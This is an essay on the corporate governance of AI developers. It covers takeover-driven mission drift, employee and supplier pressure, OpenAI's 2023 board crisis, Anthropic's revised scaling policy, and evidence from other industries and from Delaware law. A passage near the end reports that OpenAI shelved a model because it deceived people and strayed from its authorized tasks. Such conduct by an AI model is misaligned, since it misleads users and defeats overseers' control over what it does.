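In their example, scaled up here to millions, a company can make $100 million cleanly, or $150 million by a method that does $60 million of damage to outsiders. The dirty method leaves the world $10 million worse off. Suppose the company has a million shares, so each is worth $100 while it stays clean, and most of the owners would vote to keep it clean. (An owner votes that way if she gives a dollar of damage to strangers more than five-sixths of the weight she gives a dollar of profit.)

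An investor who cares only about money now offers $120 a share. He announces that if he gets a majority, he will force the remaining owners out at $110.

| | An owner sells | An owner holds on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bid fails | She gets $120, and can buy the share back for $100 | Her share is worth $100 |
| The bid succeeds | She gets $120 | She gets $110 |

She does better by selling in both cases. Her one share in a million will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it. The other owners reason the same way, and the bid succeeds. The investor pays at most $120 million for a company that will make $150 million, and the owners have sold it to a polluter whom most of them would have voted against.

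Nobody has a matching financial reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up. A buyer would have to pay $150 million for it and would then earn only $100 million by running it cleanly. Takeovers therefore push companies away from clean operation, and a board that fears a bid may drop its principles before one arrives.

Hart and Zingales admit that American law has closed much of this route. Delaware's courts make it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a lower price, and a poison pill effectively requires a bidder to win a vote first. The route was still partly open in 2017 because many boards believed they had a duty to maximize the share price. Hart and Zingales considered that belief mistaken, but the Drakes Landing ruling of July 2026 makes it look correct for ordinary Delaware corporations.

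The leading AI developers are even better protected. A hostile bidder cannot outvote the founders of Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta, and the OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors regardless of who owns the shares. These defences resemble those that Hart and Zingales suggest for a founder who wants a company to stay clean. They have less faith in mission statements, which courts rarely enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic should therefore be fairly safe from drift, according to the original theory.

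### Employees and suppliers who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that the two companies guarded against the wrong people. It says the danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a large interest in a company's future profits and whom the company cannot do without. An ordinary investor who dislikes a decision can sell or complain, but engineers can leave for a competitor within a week, and a cloud provider can switch off the servers.

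Owning stock also changes what employees want. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer earns $400,000 a year and holds $6 million of stock. A delay that cuts the share price by 20% costs the engineer $1.2 million, or three years' salary. An engineer paid only in cash would lose nothing, and might prefer a cautious company because it is more likely to keep paying wages.

Start-ups pay in stock because they have little else to offer, so the chapter looks for ways to keep stock pay but change the incentive it creates. One option is to give staff more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals, and fewer if accidents happened. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measured it would control everybody's pay. The chapter favors an outside evaluator similar to Anthropic's Trust over a board that may itself have drifted from the safety mission. Three years is also too short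 for dangers that take a decade to appear, and few recruits would wait a decade for their shares. Finally, staff who would lose money after an accident would have a reason not to report it.

Another remedy is to borrow money on special terms and use it to pay people in cash. The company would have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" only if it failed to meet its social goals, so abandoning the goals of a $1 billion bond would cost it $1 billion. A second kind of debt would carry low interest but convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. Lenders willing to accept such terms would be hard to find, especially for a private company that cannot sell securities to the public.

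That last obstacle has shrunk for Anthropic, which is now listed and, by Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, had $131 billion on hand. It could pay its staff more in cash, but a rival could still offer the same engineers stock, and many would probably take it.

Suppliers have power over Anthropic beyond the shares they own. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. A company with commitments this large has to keep growing, and a long pause would threaten its survival no matter who elected the board.

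### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The chapter's main evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. On Friday, November 17, four of the six members of the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Their only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as board chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

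The directors had the legal right to do this. They owed their duties to the charity's mission, investors could not vote them out, and they did not need a court's permission. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to OpenAI's other employees. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologized for his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor became chair.

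Both groups of superstakeholders had a lot of money at risk. Outside investors had been about to buy employees' shares, and according to the Harvard chapter, some pulled out after the dismissal and considered valuing the company at zero. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft had invested $10 billion, apparently much of it in computing credits, and its stock fell on news of the dismissal. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

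This fits the theory well, but the chapter concedes that it can only speculate about motives, and later testimony suggests that at least one employee had a different motive. Rosie Campbell, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in Musk's 2026 lawsuit that she signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would all end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. One person's recollection cannot explain hundreds of signatures, but it shows that signing is not proof of greed. The directors also made things harder for themselves by giving staff almost no reasons and having no lasting successor ready.

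### Whether safety was the cause

Participants still disagree about why the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI's new directors commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. According to Stokel-Walker, it found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, led to the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Altman gave a similar account at the trial. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and, according to Quartz (2026), testified that the board's only stated reason was that he had been less than forthcoming.

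The people who dismissed Altman also talk mostly about honesty. Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been weighing those concerns for about a year. Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her at more length.

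But some of the distrust concerned safety. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists among the board's red flags Microsoft's trial deployment of GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board had approved it. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions.

The two accounts overlap because a part-time board learns about dangerous models mainly from the chief executive, and it cannot oversee safety if it cannot believe him. However, the directors did not dismiss Altman to stop a particular model, and no evidence from the trial suggests that they thought one was about to cause a disaster. The episode therefore shows that a charity's board could not uphold its most important decision against opposition from employees and a supplier. It is weaker evidence of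 what would have happened if the board had kept Altman and blocked a release.

What followed looks more like ordinary drift from the mission. Campbell testified that OpenAI closed both of its long-term safety teams and that about half of her own team left the company. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of work, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products need huge amounts of computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily need it.

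### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people make dangerous weapons, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place, and it would stop training and deployment if it could not do so in time. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced this policy with version 3.0, which has no general commitment to pause.

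Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, and they are more specific than the word "competition" suggests:

- Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had come out.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
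- No company could meet the highest security standards alone. RAND, a research institute, had described the top level of protection against theft by foreign states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the argument that matters most for amoral drift, though Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reports a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

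Anthropic's case, which involves no bidder or rebellious workforce, resembles a puzzle that Hart and Zingales raise but do not solve. A company that stays clean loses its market to a dirty rival, which then does more damage than the company would have done. They ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway. Anthropic's answer is roughly yes, provided that it does less harm than others would. Anthropic may be sincere and even correct, but any developer can make the same argument at any time, because there is always a competitor that seems worse.

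The company kept some promises to delay. It will hold back a highly capable model if the company clearly leads the field, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it lacks them. It also kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets, not hard commitments.

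Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They add that if admitting to a dangerous capability triggers a pause, a company has a reason not to admit it. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would have broken. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and may encourage other companies to weaken their own policies. They note that Anthropic could at least have required board approval before deploying its most capable models.

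No law prevented the change, because the policy was voluntary and SB 53 lets developers weaken their frameworks. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. If Anthropic adopted version 3.0 in the same way, the trustees could comment on it but not block it. It is not publicly known whether any trustee objected. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy and lists three further versions between April 2 and May 26.

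In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organizers also cite the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed, according to the Center's newsletter.

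Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew past 5,000 people. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September over safety and joined a protest outside Anthropic's office on the day of the listing. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision and wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

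Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence of which decisions commercial pressure changed than a thousand signatures, which show what informed people believe. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and as ruling out slowing down unilaterally. If this reading is right, the company has told its investors that it needs to do what its critics most fear.

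### xAI gives up its legal form

xAI's case is the simplest. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had ended its status as a Nevada benefit corporation by May 9, 2024, without announcing it. Elon Musk was then suing OpenAI in a California state court, in an earlier version of his lawsuit, for abandoning its own mission. Later that month, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion.

The timing suggests that investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but nobody has shown that they asked for one. Musk controlled xAI and presumably made the decision himself. If so, he may have lost interest in the legal form, or never had much, rather than yielded to outside pressure. No trustee, charity or attorney general had any power to object. The practical effect is also unclear, because the balancing duty requires so little of directors. Campbell, though testifying in a case that Musk brought,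 agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

### Decisions that went the other way

Developers have also turned down money. In the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

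Anthropic's refusal is probably the clearest case of a developer accepting a commercial loss for a principle, and a simple theory of mission drift would not have predicted it. Axios wrote that the refusal had arguably renewed attention to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. That status protects directors who give up revenue on principle, but there is no public sign that the board or the Trust made the decision, or that anyone consulted the charter. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic recruit engineers and win customers who dislike military AI.

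In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organizations received the model so that they could secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. The danger was therefore real, although it was also good marketing for Anthropic.

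Anthropic restricted the model six weeks after the February change, which suggests that the change had not ended its caution. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 had removed the old policy's references to hacking, which had never been a formal risk category, so Anthropic apparently held the model back without a specific promise requiring it to. It could have used the same discretion to release the model, although a disaster would have exposed it to enormous lawsuits. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployment and then tell the board and the Trust. The sacrifice was also fairly short, because on June 9 the company put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

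OpenAI made a similar decision in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned October release. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

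Management announced this decision, and nothing public shows that the Foundation's safety committee ordered or recommended it. The committee's power to halt a release may still have influenced managers, who would rather shelve a model themselves than have directors do it. But legal and commercial concerns could also explain the decision. California had been investigating the Hugging Face attack since August, and releasing a model that strayed from its tasks would have been legally reckless. Such a model is also a worse product, since businesses will not give an agent access to their systems if it ignores instructions. The delay before the next model was only a month or two, and its cost is unknown.

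### What would settle the question

Managers acting alone could have made every one of these careful decisions. The decisions are encouraging because they show that people who run AI companies sometimes give up revenue, but company law is supposed to help when managers don't want to give it up. A better test would be a documented case in which a trust, foundation or safety committee blocked something management wanted to do, at a known cost, and the decision held after employees, suppliers and investors had had time to fight it.

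Zico Kolter's testimony about the two delays at OpenAI comes closest to showing that a safety mission can survive commercial pressure, but it does not show what management had wanted or what the delays cost. California's lawsuit against the company may make the relevant records public. Those records could also count against the safety committee, for instance by showing that it accepted every release management insisted on.

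Investors can also use this information. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its best models. A safety campaigner would hope to find evidence of these effects, which some shareholders would hope not to see.

A long record without vetoes would be hard to interpret. It could mean that managers never proposed anything reckless, that they quietly dropped plans they expected the overseers to reject, or that the overseers were afraid to object. A single veto would be only limited evidence that the overseers could withstand commercial pressure, because they might block a minor product but lose when the company's survival was at stake.

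Anthropic's policy could give the Trust a veto in one situation. Version 3.0 normally lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report themselves. But if they rely heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the danger rivals already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. That is the argument Anthropic is most likely to need if competition intensifies. If the trustees refused, the company would have to hold the model back, persuade them, or rewrite the policy.

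## Whether such rules have changed corporate conduct in other industries

AI developers have operated under trusts, foundations and public purposes for only a few years, and there are too few of these developers to compare statistically. Some of the same rules have applied for longer in other industries, where experience can show whether directors who are free to protect outsiders do so, and whether the threat of a lawsuit makes a board more careful.

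### What directors asked for when they sold their companies

In the days of corporate raiders, more than 30 American states passed constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees and other stakeholders when they negotiate a sale of the company. Supporters expected directors to use this freedom to soften the effects of takeovers. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, checked whether they did. (Tallarita is the Harvard professor who thinks corporate governance cannot replace public control of catastrophic risks.)

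*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2022) examined more than 100 sales to private equity firms, which buy whole companies to resell them at a profit. Such sales often put employees and others at risk, so directors had good reason to ask for protections, but they rarely did. In 95% of cases they negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire employees, according to Agenda (2020), which covered an early version of the study. The published version describes the few protections in the contracts as "generally cosmetic and practically inconsequential". Directors and executives did use their bargaining power to get more for shareholders and for themselves.

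The sample contains only companies whose leaders negotiated a sale, so it omits any board that turned a buyer away to protect its workers. It also contains only deals made under these statutes, so it cannot show what directors would have done without them. But if 95% of the deals left the buyer free to fire anyone, the statutes can have protected jobs in at most 5% of them.

Bebchuk and Kastiel later studied Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter with Anna Toniolo. According to a post on JD Supra, they accuse Twitter's leaders of disregarding stakeholders despite years of public commitments to them, but not of breaching their duties. The Twitter case is weaker evidence of how directors use discretion, because Delaware law pushed the board towards the highest price. In the earlier study, directors did not ask for more for stakeholders even though the law left them free to do so.

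This result probably applies well to the sale of an AI developer. Its executives would stand to gain far more money than most sellers do, and the people whom its models might harm would have no one representing them in the negotiations. Scarce engineers need a statute less than factory workers do, because a buyer has to keep them happy or lose much of what it paid for. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive reinstated within days without the help of such a statute.

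The best reason to expect a different result at Anthropic is that its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they would make nothing from a sale. The study shows how executives use their discretion when a deal makes them richer, which provides little evidence about how trustees would act. It does imply that a developer should probably not rely on its executives to protect other people's interests.

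### What studies of public benefit corporations measure

Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh outsiders' interests, which a constituency statute only permits. Researchers know a fair amount about how these companies raise money, but much less about whether they treat the public any better.

In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) studied early venture capital investments in public benefit corporations. They concluded that investors were coming to accept the form, although it might be only a secondary factor in their decisions. Dorff and colleagues also expected venture capital to stay in smaller, newly formed companies for some time. They did not foresee AI, and by June 2026 investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI together at more than $1.8 trillion.

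*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) is a newer study with a much larger sample. Chen and Mezzanotti identified every PBC registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, more than 6,000, and matched them to records of venture capital deals. Among start-ups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, against 5.6% of other companies. The gap narrowed to 2.9 percentage points when they left out companies that had switched legal form and compared start-ups founded in the same year. It stayed about the same when they controlled for industry and home state, and when they excluded deals involving impact investors, who formally seek social benefits alongside profit.

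Founders choose whether their company becomes a public benefit corporation (PBC), so the form may simply attract founders whom investors like. The controls for industry and home state are also rough, because Chen and Mezzanotti used a language model to infer both from each company's name and founding year. In a test, the model's industry labels were correct 72% of the time.

Chen and Mezzanotti have good evidence that investors do more than tolerate the public benefit corporation (PBC) form. Among companies that both converted to a PBC and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted after the first investment, when investors could usually have vetoed the change. Chen and Mezzanotti think the form mainly helps founders with social aims find investors who share them. Venture firms that had raised funds with social goals were more likely to back PBCs, and investment in PBCs fell in states that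 stopped public pension funds from considering such goals.

None of this shows that PBCs behave differently, and Chen and Mezzanotti say there is no guarantee that they do. The registration data don't record what benefit each company promised, so nobody can use them to check whether it delivered. Delaware also lets PBCs keep their benefit statements private. Outsiders may not know which companies are still PBCs. When Sam Altman defended OpenAI's plan to become a PBC in May 2025, he named xAI as another lab with that structure, but xAI had quietly given it up a year earlier.

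Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2025), as summarized by Chen and Mezzanotti, come closer to measuring conduct. They studied public companies after Nevada gave managers more freedom to pursue goals other than shareholder wealth, and found that governance weakened and investment fell. This is some evidence against giving managers more discretion without also giving someone the power to hold them to account. The fall in investment is harder to interpret for AI, where spending less on the next model might make the public safer.

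The finding about funding fits the experience of AI developers, which have raised enormous sums as PBCs. The explanation probably fits them less well, because investors with social aims cannot supply all the money that a company worth $1 trillion needs. The duty to balance is so hard to enforce that company sales under constituency statutes may be the best guide to how directors will behave under it.

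### How often oversight suits survive

Unlike both of these rules, oversight suits can make directors pay. After the Blue Bell ice cream ruling in June 2019, many lawyers expected more of these suits to succeed. In *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw*, Stuhlmiller and Mammarella (2022) counted the outcomes in the 21 published trial court opinions that later addressed whether to dismiss such claims.

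| Period | Opinions | Claims that survived | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2019 to August 2020 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| The following two years or so | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Total | 21 | 5 | 24% |

The large drop may be due to chance, because the numbers are small. If the five successes had fallen at random among the 21 opinions, four or more would have landed in the first nine about 8% of the time. Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, who practise at a Delaware law firm, also suggest that boards may have improved their procedures after the Blue Bell ruling, leaving shareholders with fewer good cases.

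The success rate of suits is a poor measure of whether the duty works, because nearly every suit would fail either if every board became careful or if judges never held careless boards liable. The rate also leaves out suits that settled or collapsed before a ruling, and it cannot include accidents that never happened because a board paid attention.

The five surviving claims each involved a breach of regulations. The companies had broken drug-testing rules, leaked oil from a pipeline, misstated their earnings, sold contaminated cancer drugs or, in Boeing's case, violated aircraft safety rules. Stuhlmiller and Mammarella explain this partly by saying that it is easier to blame the board when a company breaks the law, because it does so through its own people, whereas a business loss can have many causes outside the company.

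The closest parallel to a catastrophic AI risk is a case from the financial crisis, in which Citigroup's shareholders alleged that its directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages. The investments were lawful, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2009. Bubb and Cohen think the decision was right on its facts, because Citigroup's board had a system for monitoring risk. But they argue that the court's reasoning made later suits over business risk almost impossible to bring, and that shareholders are now worse off than before the Caremark decision, when they could at least challenge a careless board under the duty of care. A developer that takes a lawful risk with a new model would be in much the same position as Citigroup.

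More oversight claims have survived motions to dismiss since the 2022 count. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery allows another Caremark Claim to proceed beyond motion* reports two in a single month in 2025. In January 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders of eXp World Holdings, a property brokerage, proceed with a claim against its directors over their handling of sexual misconduct allegations. But it refused to extend the duty of oversight to the company's controlling shareholders. This matters for AI because founders control several of the leading developers. They can face an oversight claim as directors or officers, but under this ruling they can't face one merely because they hold the votes.

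Surviving dismissal also doesn't mean that a claim will succeed. When Meta's directors settled in July 2025, no shareholder had ever prevailed on a claim of total lack of oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law*. The Blue Bell case went to a full trial, which ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as very likely, even though their testimony about how they monitored food safety had surprised the court.

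In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) examined every Delaware oversight case since 1996 and called the supposed revolution in oversight law "more rhetoric than reality". Courts rarely hold directors liable. But Shiman also finds that the apparent threat of liability has changed what boards do, so the duty may affect behaviour even if the lawsuits fail.

It is hard to tell how much of that change the duty caused. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on programmes to prevent wrongdoing, according to *Conceptualizing Caremark*, but they do so partly because prosecutors and regulators can punish them. Some of these programmes exist mainly to look good if something goes wrong, and a study that measured success by counting committees and compliance staff would include them.

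### Boeing after its settlement

Boeing is the best single case because its directors faced another safety failure after settling a shareholder suit over the 737 MAX crashes. The $237 million settlement was the largest ever in a Delaware oversight case, according to Romanek's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case*.

By the time of the door-plug accident in January 2024, Boeing's board had a safety committee and received detailed reports on manufacturing problems. The directors evidently knew more than their predecessors had, but that did not prevent the accident.

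The judge who dismissed the shareholders' second suit agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the court saw the warnings in the board's reports as "yellow flags" at most. They represent Boeing, so they have reason to present the ruling favourably. They add that, by the shareholders' own account, Boeing had adjusted or delayed production targets as conditions changed. This is the closest the case comes to evidence that safety concerns affected production as well as the information the board received.

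Nobody can tell from one company how much the settlement achieved. Regulators, airlines and the public were also pressing Boeing to improve after the crashes, and the company might have had more accidents without the new arrangements. The ruling doesn't help much either, because the judge had to decide whether the directors had acted in bad faith, not whether the aircraft had become safer.

Lawyers drew mainly procedural advice from the case. Nelles and colleagues recommend clear committee mandates, ways to pass problems up to the board, and records of how the company followed up. Romanek adds that good records may convince shareholders' lawyers, before they sue, that they have no case.

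A settlement of Boeing's size would also put less pressure on the people who run an AI developer. An Anthropic co-founder's stock was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a co-founder who paid the whole $237 million alone would lose little more than 1% of that. Insurance also often covers such settlements. Outside directors have less money and more reason to worry, which may be a reason to let them make the decisions about safety.

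AI products also change faster than aircraft. Boeing had several years between the crashes and the door plug failure to change how information reached its board, and it was still making much the same aircraft. An AI developer may release several models in one year, so a reporting system designed after one accident could be tracking the wrong danger by the time of the next. If the first accident were catastrophic, any reform it prompted would also come too late.

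### Foundations, employee directors and named managers

Three other kinds of rule have operated outside AI for years: foundation control of companies, which is common in Denmark; employee seats on German boards; and personal responsibility for named managers in British banks. Developers and legislators could copy any of them, but a rule that worked well in its original setting might not work well for AI.

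Evidence that foundation-controlled companies survive longer or plan further ahead would be encouraging for OpenAI, but it would not show that they protect outsiders, since a company can do both and still cause harm. The most informative comparison would be with companies that needed as much outside capital as OpenAI does, because a foundation is under much less pressure if it never has to ask investors for another $10 billion.

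The effects of employee directors on wages and investment, which researchers would naturally study, matter mostly to the company and its staff. An AI developer's engineers might use board seats to demand more testing or, since many of them own stock, an earlier release. A study would have to look at decisions where the staff's financial interest conflicted with public safety.

British banking is probably the closest match to advanced AI development, because a bank can also do great damage to people who never dealt with it. However, if the British rule on named managers made banks safer, that would be evidence for combining named managers with a strong regulator. A developer that only put names on an organization chart would lack the regulator.

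### Which rules have evidence behind them, and what study would tell

The strongest evidence suggests that letting directors consider other people's interests changes very little if nobody has the power to make them do so. British reformers who want to widen section 172 should take this seriously. There is some evidence for oversight liability, mostly that it changes how boards organize and record their work, and it is strongest where a public rule already exists. There is good evidence that the PBC form doesn't put investors off, but that is not a reason to expect safer models.

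Waiting to see which AI developers cause disasters would be a terrible way to test whether a rule works, and it would not work. Using invented figures, suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a new rule would halve that chance. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes would be two without the rule and one with it. The chance of having no catastrophe in that decade would be 13% without the rule and 37% with it, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the rule had worked.

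Researchers therefore need to study frequent events, and food safety would be a good place to start. The Blue Bell ruling increased the legal risk for directors of Delaware food companies in June 2019, so a study could compare those companies' inspection results before and after that date with those of food companies incorporated elsewhere. Inspections would be a better measure than recalls, since a company that starts looking harder for listeria may recall more food at first. If other states' courts follow Delaware, the comparison would understate the effect.

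A similar study could show whether PBCs behave differently. Chen and Mezzanotti have the dates on which companies converted. Researchers could match those dates to public records of pollution and workplace safety violations to see whether companies improved more after converting than similar companies that did not convert. For oversight suits, Cox, Thomas and Bai built a more complete sample than a count of published opinions in *Shareholder Litigation in Delaware*. They collected 2,958 separate fiduciary suits filed between 2004 and 2019 and recorded more than 100 facts about each one.

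At AI developers, the most useful events to count would be requests by safety staff to delay a release for more testing. For each request, a researcher would record who decided, how long any delay lasted and what it cost. Because there are so few companies, the best comparison may be within a single developer, before and after it gives a committee the power to stop a release. The number of requests could mislead, because staff who expect a refusal may stop asking, so the researcher would also have to interview staff, preferably including some who had left.

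## Whether developers can escape by choosing where to incorporate

Even a rule that made boards more careful would achieve little if a developer could avoid it by filing a form. An American company can do roughly that, because it can choose which state charters it, and that state's company law applies even if the company has no office, staff or customers there.

### The internal affairs doctrine

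Under the internal affairs doctrine, only the state of incorporation may regulate the relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders. The leading modern statement of the doctrine is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc.* (2005). The court reasoned that directors have a right to know which law will apply to their conduct, and that a company subject to several states' rules would face contradictory requirements. It held that the Constitution requires the doctrine in all but the rarest cases.

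The doctrine does not cover the rights of outsiders. A family that sues over a chatbot relies on tort law, which a developer cannot change by incorporating elsewhere. Direct regulation also depends on where a developer does business. California's SB 53 makes no exception for developers from other states, and the EU AI Act applies to anyone who supplies models to the EU market.

Microsoft and xAI's parent company are incorporated outside Delaware, so a stricter duty of oversight under Delaware law would not bind them.

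### How a company moves

A Delaware company usually leaves by converting into a corporation of another state. The board adopts a resolution, the shareholders vote, and the company files a certificate of conversion. Section 266 of the Delaware Code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires approval by a majority of the outstanding shares entitled to vote. The company keeps its property, contracts and staff, and does not have to move its offices. Converting can also save money. *The race for corporate America* (Anderson, 2026) describes a small Colorado drug company that told its shareholders Nevada would charge it $650 a year instead of $200,000 in Delaware fees.

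A founder with most of the votes can approve a move alone. Shareholders of Dell, the computer maker, backed its move to Texas with 97% of the vote, according to Revell (2026), in *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*, but Michael Dell controls most of those votes, so the figure says little about what other investors wanted. Mark Zuckerberg could do the same at Meta, which was reportedly considering a move, according to Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers (2026), in *Is “DExit” real?*

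The need for the board's consent is a more serious obstacle at the two developers with unusual structures. Directors chosen by Anthropic's Trust could refuse to propose a move, and OpenAI's Foundation can replace any director who proposes one.

Courts will rarely stop a move that the board and shareholders have approved. When TripAdvisor's controlling shareholder favoured a move to Nevada, other investors objected that it would shield him from future lawsuits. In 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule still protected the decision. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule to Clear Day Approval* notes that stricter review may apply if a company moves to avoid pending or threatened litigation. A developer worried about safety suits therefore has a reason to leave before anything goes wrong.

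### Delaware's response

Delaware has a lot to lose if companies leave, because franchise tax supplies roughly 30% of its operating budget, according to Hoggatt and colleagues. In January 2024 the Court of Chancery cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay award at Tesla. It treated him as a controlling shareholder for that deal, although he held only 21.9% of the stock. Tesla then reincorporated in Texas, and other companies later left Delaware too.

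In March 2025 Delaware's legislature passed SB 21. The act protects approved deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, and narrows shareholders' right to inspect company records. It also requires a minority shareholder to hold at least about a third of the company to count as a controller, so Musk's stake in Tesla would have been too small.

Shareholders argued that the act violated Delaware's constitution by taking away the Court of Chancery's power to do equity and by destroying claims that had already arisen (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). The state's Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. Defendants who follow the approved procedure now avoid court orders as well as damages, as Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of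 SB21 Provisions*.

None of this concerned AI, but Delaware's reaction to losing some well-known companies over one unpopular ruling suggests that it is unlikely to pass the first strict company law for AI developers.

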